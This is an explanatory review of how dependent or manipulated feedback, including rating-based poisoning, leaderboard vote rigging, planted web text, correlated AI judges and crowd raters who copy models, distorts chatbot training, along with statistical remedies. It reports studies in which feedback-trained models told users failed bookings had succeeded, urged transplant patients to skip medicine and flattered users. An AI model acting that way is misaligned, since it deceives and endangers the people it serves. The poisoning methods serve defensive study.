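Asking raters to confirm their choices might not reveal such errors either. Wu had 50 paid participants compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each and explain some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the next page labeled the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 cases. In 21%, they defended the substituted answer by citing details found only in it, such as a list of steps.

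The 91% figure probably overstates how completely people were fooled. In about a third of the cases, the explanation matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, so some people may have written from memory without reading the page closely. The page also displayed only one answer, which made the switch harder to spot. The experiment suggests that many people have weak preferences between chatbot answers, but it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

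### A few hundred ratings on one topic

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what one user could do with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained a small open-weight model on 2,000 ratings. Of these, 200 promoted something false or unsafe, and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. They then asked the model about the target topic in normal conversations, without the prompts used to collect the ratings. The table gives the share of its answers that matched what the 200 ratings promoted.

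| What the 200 ratings promoted | Questions with two options | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

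Adding honest ratings gave little protection. When they outnumbered the false ones by 100 to 1, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of false ratings, not their share of the total. They cite 2025 research by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who found the same pattern when they planted harmful examples in other kinds of training data.

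In a separate run, the researchers put false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then chose the false claim 97% of the time when given two options and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These rates are an upper bound on how much such training can change a model's beliefs, and they would be relevant if someone inside the company tampered with the data.

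Ordinary users have much less effect when the model has to bring up an invented fact by itself. Even when half of 10,000 ratings promoted the invented animal or the false news, only 16% of open-ended answers repeated the claim. With a different training method and 200 false ratings, the model repeated the claim in only 11% of answers to two-option questions and 5% of open-ended answers. Users could push the model toward insecure code more easily, perhaps because it could already write such code and training only had to make it do so more often.

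The experiments used models far smaller than today's leading chatbots, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers could not test. The results are good evidence that a few hundred ratings can shift a small model between answers it was already fairly likely to give. They do little to show that one user could make a leading chatbot say that a made-up animal exists.

### Why a narrow target needs fewer voices

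Suppose a chatbot receives a million ratings, and 400 of them compare a correct answer about tipping in one city with an incorrect one. If honest users prefer the correct answer 60% of the time, they split 240 to 160. A group of 81 people who all choose the incorrect answer can reverse the result, although they supply less than 0.01% of all ratings.

If the group instead wanted longer answers on every subject, and honest users preferred short answers in 60% of a million comparisons, it would need more than 200,000 members. In both cases the group needs about a sixth of the ratings on its target, the same threshold as for a bloc in a simple majority vote. If the chatbot gained another million ratings but none about tipping in that city, 81 people would still be enough.

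In real training, a reward model doesn't keep a separate tally for each question, so ratings about tipping in other cities might weaken the group's influence, or the group's ratings might change the model's answers about those cities. The company may also train on only a sample of its feedback. But there is little reason to expect ratings on unrelated subjects to push the tipping answer in either direction, so adding more of them won't reliably offset the group's ratings.

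Small groups of honest users benefit from this too. The ten wheelchair users who asked about steps might be too few to change a chatbot's behaviour in general, but they could be most of the people who ever raise the subject.

### Tay and the flattering update

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter and other social networks in March 2016. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Tay was supposed to learn more about language as it talked to more people. Tay soon began posting offensive messages. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised and wrote that within 24 hours Tay had suffered a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

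Lee did not explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users could tell Tay to repeat a phrase, and that Tay would also add the phrase to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated what users told it to say, the group did not change what Tay had learned. The case is good evidence that a small group can quickly embarrass a company, but weaker evidence that a small group can retrain a model.

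The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved real training on user feedback, but OpenAI did not report any coordination among users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

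Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the live test had gone well. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Flattery affects answers on almost every subject, so a small group would have struggled to produce this change, but many users who shared a taste for it could have. Removing fake accounts would not have helped, because the ratings could all have been sincere and from real people.

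### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank AI models by popular vote. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking if the site had no effective defences. In a simulation based on past votes, 322 dishonest votes lifted a model that already had nearly 48,000 votes from fifth place to fourth, and about 3,100 lifted it to first. Because the site chooses which models a user sees, an attacker would have needed to view about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,100 votes.

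*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient strategy. In simulations, hundreds of dishonest votes could improve a model's rank even though the site had already collected about 1.7 million. Neither team interfered with the live rankings. Chatbot Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate them, and it worked with the first team to strengthen its defences.

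A few votes can also swap the ranks of two models with almost the same score, without changing either score much. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first on one platform, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. On a different benchmark, MT-bench, they had to remove 2.74% of the ratings to change the leader. A couple of careless voters can therefore decide a close ranking, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

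Leaderboard votes rank finished models and don't retrain them, so the simulations show how few votes can change a published ranking, but not how many ratings it would take to change a model's behaviour.

### Planting false text online

Some groups try to influence AI systems without rating anything. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a 2026 campaign to fill the internet with misleading material, in the hope that future models will learn from it and become less useful. Some participants see this as a protest against AI companies.

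AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group that gained 46,000 followers within months of its creation in January. After members coordinated their posts, the search engine DuckDuckGo for a time showed users an AI summary saying that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit said it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

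This route doesn't depend on the number of users. A search summary can repeat a false claim from a web page as soon as the search returns that page, without anyone retraining the model, so the rabies story doesn't show that the group changed what a model had learned. Checking every thumbs-up for fake accounts would not have stopped the false claim, because it came from a web page, not a rating.

Planted text may still work best on narrow subjects. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that someone can influence what an AI system says about a topic without publishing much on it. Ford compared the groups to companies that write web pages to get AI systems to recommend their brands. A restaurant owners' association could try to influence a chatbot by publishing a few articles that say waiters in its city don't rely on tips. Users who read the chatbot's summary of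 those articles might honestly rate it as correct.

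## What happens when users and models share a source?

Users who have read the restaurant owners' articles may approve of a chatbot's answer based on them. The answer and the approval then both come from the articles, so the approval isn't an independent check on the chatbot.

AI can also be the shared source. This happens when developers use models as raters, when human raters ask a model what to write, and when a chatbot influences the people whose feedback later trains it.

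### Nine AI judges, about two votes

Developers often ask language models to rate answers because this is easier to scale than hiring people. Some use a panel of models from several companies, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the effective-number formula, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

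That formula can be misleading about majority votes, but Kohli also measured how often the majority was right. The last column of the table shows the result for simulated judges with the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items but independent errors.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority right | Best single judge right | Majority right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
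| Relating two sentences (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, although a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know which member that was. In the main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or one in 11. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases.

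Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent ones on the first three tasks. This comparison favours people, because their own majority defines the right answer. If most annotators share a mistake, it counts as correct, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong. But RewardBench doesn't define the right answer by that majority, and the AI judges' effective number was lowest there, so Kohli's scoring of errors can't explain all of the judges' dependence. Newer models may be more or less correlated than these nine.

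AI judges can also be easy to sway. Wu repeated the swapped-choice experiment with fifteen of them. They nearly always noticed the swap when they could see their earlier reasoning, but missed it more than half the time when Wu removed that reasoning. Explicit social pressure made them comply almost every time. Showing judges one another's verdicts may make their votes even less independent.

### How often should independent advisers disagree?

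A panel of independent AI judges should disagree often, so disagreement alone is not a reason for a developer to worry. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often a user who consults several models will find at least two on each side of a yes-or-no question. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the panel splits this way 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost certain to be right.

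As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. Which gets there faster depends on p, the probability that each adviser is right:

1. The chance of no visible split shrinks roughly like pᴷ, where K is the number of advisers, because the likeliest way to avoid a split is for nearly all of them to be right.
2. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like [4p(1 − p)]^(K/2).
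3. The two shrink at the same rate when p² = 4p(1 − p), which gives p = 4/5.

If advisers are right less than 80% of the time, adding more of them eventually makes a split more likely than a correct majority. At 70%, this first happens with 14 advisers, who split 95% of the time and whose majority is right 94% of the time. When those 14 split as closely as 8 to 6, the majority has only about an 85% chance of being right.

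Sasahara and colleagues also simulated panels with correlated errors. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With moderate correlation, they were all wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with strong correlation about once in 66. Sasahara and colleagues did not test real panels, but Kohli's nine judges show the same problem. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

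Letting uncertain models abstain would remove some errors. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) models voters who use practice questions to learn how reliable they are, then vote only if they are confident enough. Karge proves that a large group of such voters still reliably finds the right answer, and suggests using the method to reduce false statements by groups of language models. But the proof assumes that the voters' private judgments are independent. If all the models learned the same false claim about waiters' pay and did well on the practice questions, they would all vote confidently for the wrong answer.

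### People who answer with a model's help

Human raters are a weaker check on AI judges if they consult a model themselves. Most of the evidence that people do this comes from paid online surveys, where participants have a reason to finish quickly.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 for a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. In the basic version, they flagged four of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific, a recruitment site geared towards academic research, and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for paid online tasks. They had no way to confirm that anyone they flagged had used AI.

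The flagged answers were more alike than the others. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153. Flagged participants also asked drone operators to delete personal data less often, in 11% of their answers compared with 30% of the other participants' answers. But about 41 of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk, so these differences may partly reflect who uses that site.

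Earlier estimates fall between the two sites' figures. In 2023 Veselovsky and others estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model for a summarising task. In 2025 Zhang and others reported that 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one to answer open-ended questions. Asking people not to use AI has had mixed results. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants who had been asked not to use it, but *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a model anyway.

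Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model had written. Nine of the 155 reported using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

It is less clear how often AI agents complete whole surveys without a person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents in 2026 and found agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk but at most 1% on every other site. Even the responses it detected looked more like the work of older survey bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study and built its detector, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders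 cannot check the detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

The opinion-leader model shows why these percentages matter. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time on their own, but some copy an AI model that gives them all the same answer. If 8% copy it, the majority of a large group will still be right when the AI model is wrong, though only by about 55% to 45%. If 34% copy it, which is above the threshold of about 17%, the majority will be right only when the AI model is. This could improve the ratings on factual questions if the AI model is more accurate than the raters. But if the developer wants to know what people prefer, even an excellent model's answers can't replace their own.

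These measurements come from surveys and writing tasks, not from people who compare chatbot answers for training. A rater who only clicks a thumbs-up saves little time by asking a model, but one who must compare two long answers and explain the choice could save a lot.

### When a chatbot influences its own users

Ordinary users may get their opinions from the chatbot they are rating. Suppose 55% of users think diners in a city don't need to tip, and the chatbot learns to tell everyone the same. If a tenth of the users who still disagree adopt the chatbot's view each time the developer retrains it, agreement rises to 84% after ten rounds, although nobody has found any new evidence.

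The extra agreement is not evidence about what waiters earn or whether diners should tip. But if the question is whether the city has a tipping norm, the chatbot could make its own answer true by persuading enough people to abandon the norm.

Researchers have observed parts of this loop outside simulations. Kohli cites 2025 research by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who found that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, so people who use rival chatbots may still get similar answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Padmakumar and He that people who write with a model's help produce more similar texts. According to Xu and Malkin, Yakura and colleagues found that people have become more likely to use words that language models favour, such as "delve". These findings concern language more than opinions, and none of these studies tracks a view from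 a chatbot to its users and back into training.

Training on feedback can also reward a model for influencing users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open-weight model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made the model more likely to produce conversations like the best-rated ones and less likely to produce conversations like the worst-rated ones, and the next round used the updated model.

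In one setting, users were unsure whether to take a risk, such as skipping a dose of medicine after an organ transplant. The simulated users who took the risk had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the model learned to encourage risk-taking. In another setting, the model tried to book something for a user but got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

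The researchers then made only 2% of users in a therapy-like setting reward harmful encouragement, and gave the model notes about each user's character. The model learned to give harmful advice to users whose notes described them as gullible, while treating the others appropriately. Ratings from the other 98% offered little protection because they taught the model how to treat people with different notes. The model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

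Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety training data improved the model's test scores but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to talk users out of making them.

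The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit users who reward harmful answers, even if they are rare, provided it can recognise them. It doesn't show how common such users are, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward those answers. The closest case in a deployed system is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, where user feedback had probably amplified flattery. However, OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, not one aimed at particular users.

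### What users notice and models miss

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' complaints contain information that models often lack. A developer who responds to the problems above by ignoring users and having models correct one another could lose that information.

The researchers took 500 answers to difficult questions and had a model plant four kinds of error in them, such as swapping a name or reversing cause and effect. Other models then tried to improve the flawed answers, with or without feedback about the error. The researchers ran the same comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations, using what the users had written. The table shows how often the revisions fixed the problem.

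| Test | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the larger model's success on planted errors to 90%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a judge, often failed to recognise these improvements. The researchers selected cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, then asked the judge which revision was better. For the larger model's revisions, it picked the one with the fix in 55% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of cases from real conversations. The same judge had identified the fixes when told what to look for, which suggests that it mainly lacked the information in the complaint.

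Models also tended to miss the same errors when judging as when writing. When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, but 72% on errors it could fix only with feedback. A developer who relies on a model to check its own answers is therefore most likely to miss the errors that users could have pointed out.

The feedback about planted errors came from the model that had planted them, so it was better informed than most users would be. The real conversations are a fairer test of what users know, but their results are less certain because human checkers agreed only weakly with the AI judge about which revisions had fixed the problem. The team gave models the feedback only when revising answers, and expects it to help in training too but did not test this.

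## Can a learner detect dependence and correct for it?

If a developer knew which complaints were prompted by one article, or came from one owner's 200 accounts, it could discount or remove them. Usually it sees only the ratings, and it can't tell from those whether users agree because they know the answer or because they share a mistake. Every correction for dependence therefore needs some further information or assumption.

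### Two explanations for the same votes

Suppose three users answer many yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct half the time. Their answers could arise in either of these ways:

- Shared knowledge: each user separately gives the correct answer with probability 0.9.
- Shared source: all three read a newspaper that chooses its answers by tossing a coin. Each user separately repeats the newspaper's answer with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives the opposite one.

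| Votes on a question | Shared knowledge | Shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Three "yes" | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Two "yes", one "no" | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| One "yes", two "no" | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Three "no" | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Probability that the majority is right | 97% | 50% |

The votes match because the calculation is the same in both cases, with the newspaper's answer taking the place of the truth. For example, the probability of three "yes" votes is ½ · 0.9³ + ½ · 0.1³ = 0.365. Adding users or questions would not help, since each pattern of votes would still have the same probability under both explanations.

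*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) shows that even if three people's errors are independent, counts of how often they agree and disagree leave two possible sets of grades. If one set has each person right 90% of the time, the other has each person wrong 90% of the time, with all the correct answers reversed. Corrada-Emmanuel chooses the set with the higher total accuracy. This choice requires a weaker assumption than Condorcet's, because it allows for someone who is usually wrong.

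These grades can improve on a majority vote. In one test, three small AI models labelled 20,000 American census records by whether the person had a job. Corrada-Emmanuel had trained them on separate data to keep their errors nearly independent. The majority vote mislabelled 3,003 records, and using the grades would have reduced that to 1,720. But 90% of the records had the same correct label, so giving every record that label would have produced only 2,000 errors.

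*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses a fourth rater to look for dependence, grading the raters in every possible group of three and comparing the grades. In its experiments, the grades matched when the raters' errors were only weakly correlated and differed when the correlations were strong. This test can expose two raters who copy each other, but it would miss the dependence among four readers of the coin-tossing newspaper. Every group of three would produce the same grades, because the method would treat the newspaper's answers as the truth each time.

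### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is to include some questions with known answers. The majority of the three informed users would have a 75% chance of getting ten such questions all right, while the newspaper's readers would have about a 0.1% chance. These questions have to resemble the ones whose answers are unknown, since a source can be reliable about restaurant opening hours and wrong about waiters' pay.

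We can also use known answers to measure how far people's errors overlap, which we can't work out from their accuracy alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two readers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, but if the first reader makes every error the second makes, both accept it 5% of the time. A developer who investigated only their disagreements would catch 90% of the second reader's errors if the errors were independent, but none if the first reader shared them all.

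Timing can reveal copying. If the share of users who think waiters live on tips jumps from 40% to 70% the day after an article appears, the article probably caused the change. If the share was already 70% before the article, the article explains much less. Developers can also ask users where they learned something, or look for many accounts that share an internet address. These methods suggest which reports to count together, but they don't show whether the copied claim is true.

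When each person answers many questions, shared unusual mistakes are especially good evidence of dependence. Suppose two students get the same ten questions wrong on an exam with five options per question. If each had independently picked one of the four wrong options at random, they would have chosen the same wrong answer on all ten about once in a million times. Real students are drawn to the same tempting mistakes, so a match is more likely than that. Agreement on correct answers is much weaker evidence, because good students agree on those anyway.

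The same problem limits methods that look for predictable raters. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) measures how well we can infer one person's label from everyone else's, but a person may be predictable because they copy others or because they are accurate.

Most chatbot users are hard to study in these ways because they rate a few answers from their own conversations, so two users rarely judge the same answer. Hired raters can all label the same items, which gives a developer much more data for detecting dependence.

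### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to combine doctors' assessments of patients when nobody knew the correct ones. Developers now use it to combine labels from people or AI models. It works as follows:

1. Guess the correct answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error.
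3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the probability that k is the correct answer is proportional to

π(k) · C₁(k, v₁) · C₂(k, v₂) · … · C_M(k, v_M).

Here π(k) is how common answer k is, v₁ is the first rater's vote, and C₁(k, v₁) is the probability that this rater would cast that vote if k were correct. Suppose Anna is right 90% of the time and says "yes", while Beth and Chad are each right 60% of the time and say "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, Anna's vote makes the odds 9 to 1 for "yes", and the other two votes reduce them to 4 to 1, so the method chooses "yes" even though the majority said "no".

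*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method when raters have different patterns of error. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), two of twelve raters were usually wrong, and five raters labelled each item. The method recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, compared with 87.3% for majority voting. Without the two bad raters, its advantage fell to between 3 and 3.5 percentage points. Neither version of the simulation included raters who copied one another.

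Multiplying the probabilities in step 3 is valid only if the users are independent given the correct answer. Suppose three users always repeat a blog that is right 60% of the time, and two careful users work alone and are each right 80% of the time. The three copiers win every majority vote, so step 2 estimates that they are always right and that the careful users are right only 56% of the time, which is how often each agrees with the blog. The method then follows the blog on every question and is right 60% of the time. Counting the three copiers as one voter would raise this to 83%.

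A few known answers can help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, and used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. But it still assumed that the two models' errors were independent, and Kohli's panel of AI judges gives us reason to doubt that assumption.

A 2016 paper by Ariel Jaffe, Ethan Fetaya and colleagues extends the method to dependent raters. The extension can be illustrated by scoring each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as −1, then multiplying two users' votes on each question. If the answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no" and the users' errors are independent, the average product is (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the users' probabilities of being right. For four independent users who are each right 80% of the time, the average product is 0.36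 for every pair.

Now suppose the first two users read the same blog and their average product rises to 0.8. With only three users, we could explain this if the first two were right 95% of the time and the third 70%. With a fourth user, that explanation fails, because the third and fourth would both have to be right 70% of the time, and their average product would then be 0.16 instead of the 0.36 we observe. Jaffe and colleagues use such patterns to find groups of dependent raters. They then add a hidden variable for each group, which here would represent the blog, and treat the members' ratings as noisy reports of that variable. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) looks for hostile raters similarly, by studying which pairs agree more or less often than independent raters should.

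The extension needs at least three sources that are independent of one another. If everyone reads the blog, the extension will treat the blog as the truth, just as the original method does.

Both versions also assume that each question has one correct answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) objects that Dawid and Skene's method discards the spread of opinion. If 70% of users think diners ought to tip, the method treats the other 30% as mistaken. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) therefore advises researchers to check first whether people are disagreeing about a single truth or interpreting the question differently.

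### Agreement between usual opponents

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it as helpful. It estimates who usually disagrees from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. The basic model, which Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter described in 2022, predicts each rating as

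μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user rates, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the user's position on the main line of disagreement (f_u) by the note's slant (f_n), so it captures support that comes from taking a side. Only i_n counts towards showing the note, and it had to reach 0.40 in the original version.

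We could use the same rule for chatbot answers. Suppose diners and waiters usually disagree about tipping and are placed at +1 and −1 on the line. If we ignore differences in generosity and the penalties that keep the estimates small, an answer's general score, μ + i_n, is the midpoint between the two groups' approval rates.

| Answer | Diners who approve | Waiters who approve | Approval overall | General score |
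|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 95% of 900 | 15% of 100 | 87% | 0.55 |
| Answer both groups like | 75% of 500 | 75% of 500 | 75% | 0.75 |
| One-sided answer, with 100 fake diners | 95.5% of 1,000 | 15% of 100 | 88% | 0.55 |
| One-sided answer, with 100 fake waiters | 95% of 900 | 57.5% of 200 | 88% | 0.76 |

Copying among diners hardly matters, because more support from the same side barely changes the score. But an attacker who gets 100 accounts to pass as waiters can make the one-sided answer rank first. On Community Notes, the accounts would first have to build a record of rating notes the way the other side does.

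The notes that X shows are usually accurate. In 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. But the rule also holds back many good notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had written accurate notes. It found that X had not shown those notes to all users on 74% of the posts. In simulations by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues in 2025, hostile raters who made up 5–20% of all raters could block a helpful note by rating strategically.

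Agreement across a divide is good evidence only if the two sides would make different mistakes. If diners and waiters have all read the same out-of-date article, they can agree on a false figure. For questions of value, the rule finds answers that both sides can accept. This helps avoid conflict but doesn't show that the answers are right. The rule also depends on which division the model has found, so it gives no special protection to a group whose problem has nothing to do with the split between diners and waiters.

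In 2025 Haiwen Li and colleagues, including members of the Community Notes team, proposed training language models this way. In their method, "reinforcement learning from community feedback", a model learns to write notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. They warned that the model might learn to write polished but misleading notes. Anthropic tried a related rule in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. It selected principles partly by multiplying the approval rates of different opinion groups. By that rule, the one-sided answer in the table would score 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.14, against 0.56 for the answer both groups like.

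### Answers more popular than people expect

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. They ask each person for their answer and for a prediction of what share of people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people gave it than the crowd predicted.

Suppose a misleading article has led most users to think that waiters don't live on tips. If waiters do live on tips, 35% of users will say so, and if they don't, 10% will. Users know both figures but not which one applies, so they predict a share between 10% and 35%. The actual share must then be above the average prediction if waiters do live on tips, and below it if they don't.

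If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct beforehand, users who say "yes" would predict that 29% of users say "yes", and users who say "no" would predict 20%. If the truth is "yes", the average prediction is about 24%. The actual share is higher, at 35%, so the method picks "yes" although 65% of users said "no".

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about subjects such as US state capitals, skin lesions and art prices. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On one question, most people wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected most others to get it wrong.

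The method assumes that people understand how opinions would differ if the truth were different. If 10% of users believe a conspiracy theory and everyone else guesses that only 3% do, the theory will be surprisingly popular. The method is also easy to manipulate. In a crowd of 1,000 from the tipping example, an attacker could add 114 accounts that vote "no" and predict that everyone will say "yes". The predicted share of "yes" answers would then rise just above the actual share, and the method would pick "no".

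It has no clear use for questions of value if they lack a correct answer. The predictions may still help a developer learn a norm, because Bicchieri's definition of a social norm depends on what people expect of one another, which a count of opinions leaves out.

### Paying people for honest reports

A developer can reward raters for correct answers if it knows them. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead bases each rater's reward on other raters' reports. Paying people simply for agreeing would encourage everyone to give the most common answer. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway:

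payment = (1 if two raters agree on an item they both judged, otherwise 0) − (1 if their reports on two different items match, otherwise 0).

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct and two raters each judge them correctly 80% of the time, independently. If both report honestly, their reports match 68% of the time when they rate the same answer and 50% of the time when they rate different answers. Each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. A rater who calls everything correct earns nothing on average, and one who always reports the opposite of what they think loses 0.18.

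But raters can earn more by colluding. Suppose they agree to call every long answer correct and every short one incorrect, and half the answers are long. Their labels then always match when they rate the same answer, and match half the time when they rate different ones. They each earn 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest raters, without checking whether any answer is correct. The payment rule can't distinguish shared knowledge from a shared cue, for the same reason that we couldn't identify the coin-tossing newspaper from votes alone.

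In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues ran an earlier version of peer prediction as a repeated online game, and participants learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Most of those whose pay did not depend on others' reports told the truth. In 2016 Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown proved that this problem is unavoidable if raters can coordinate on some feature of the items that takes little effort to observe. They also found that it can be better to check a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator and pay a fixed amount for the rest.

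Ordinary users are not paid for a thumbs-down. Even if they were, a restaurant owner who wants a chatbot to stop recommending tips would gain more from changing its answer than from a rater's fee.

### Limiting each person's influence

A developer who can't tell which users are honest can still limit how much each one affects the result. In 2007 Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami published the influence limiter, which makes new accounts earn their influence. In simplified form, an account with reputation R gets influence β, which equals R up to a maximum of 1. The system updates its prediction to

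(1 − β) · old prediction + β · account's report.

Once the system learns the outcome, it changes the account's reputation by

β · (squared error of the old prediction − squared error of the report).

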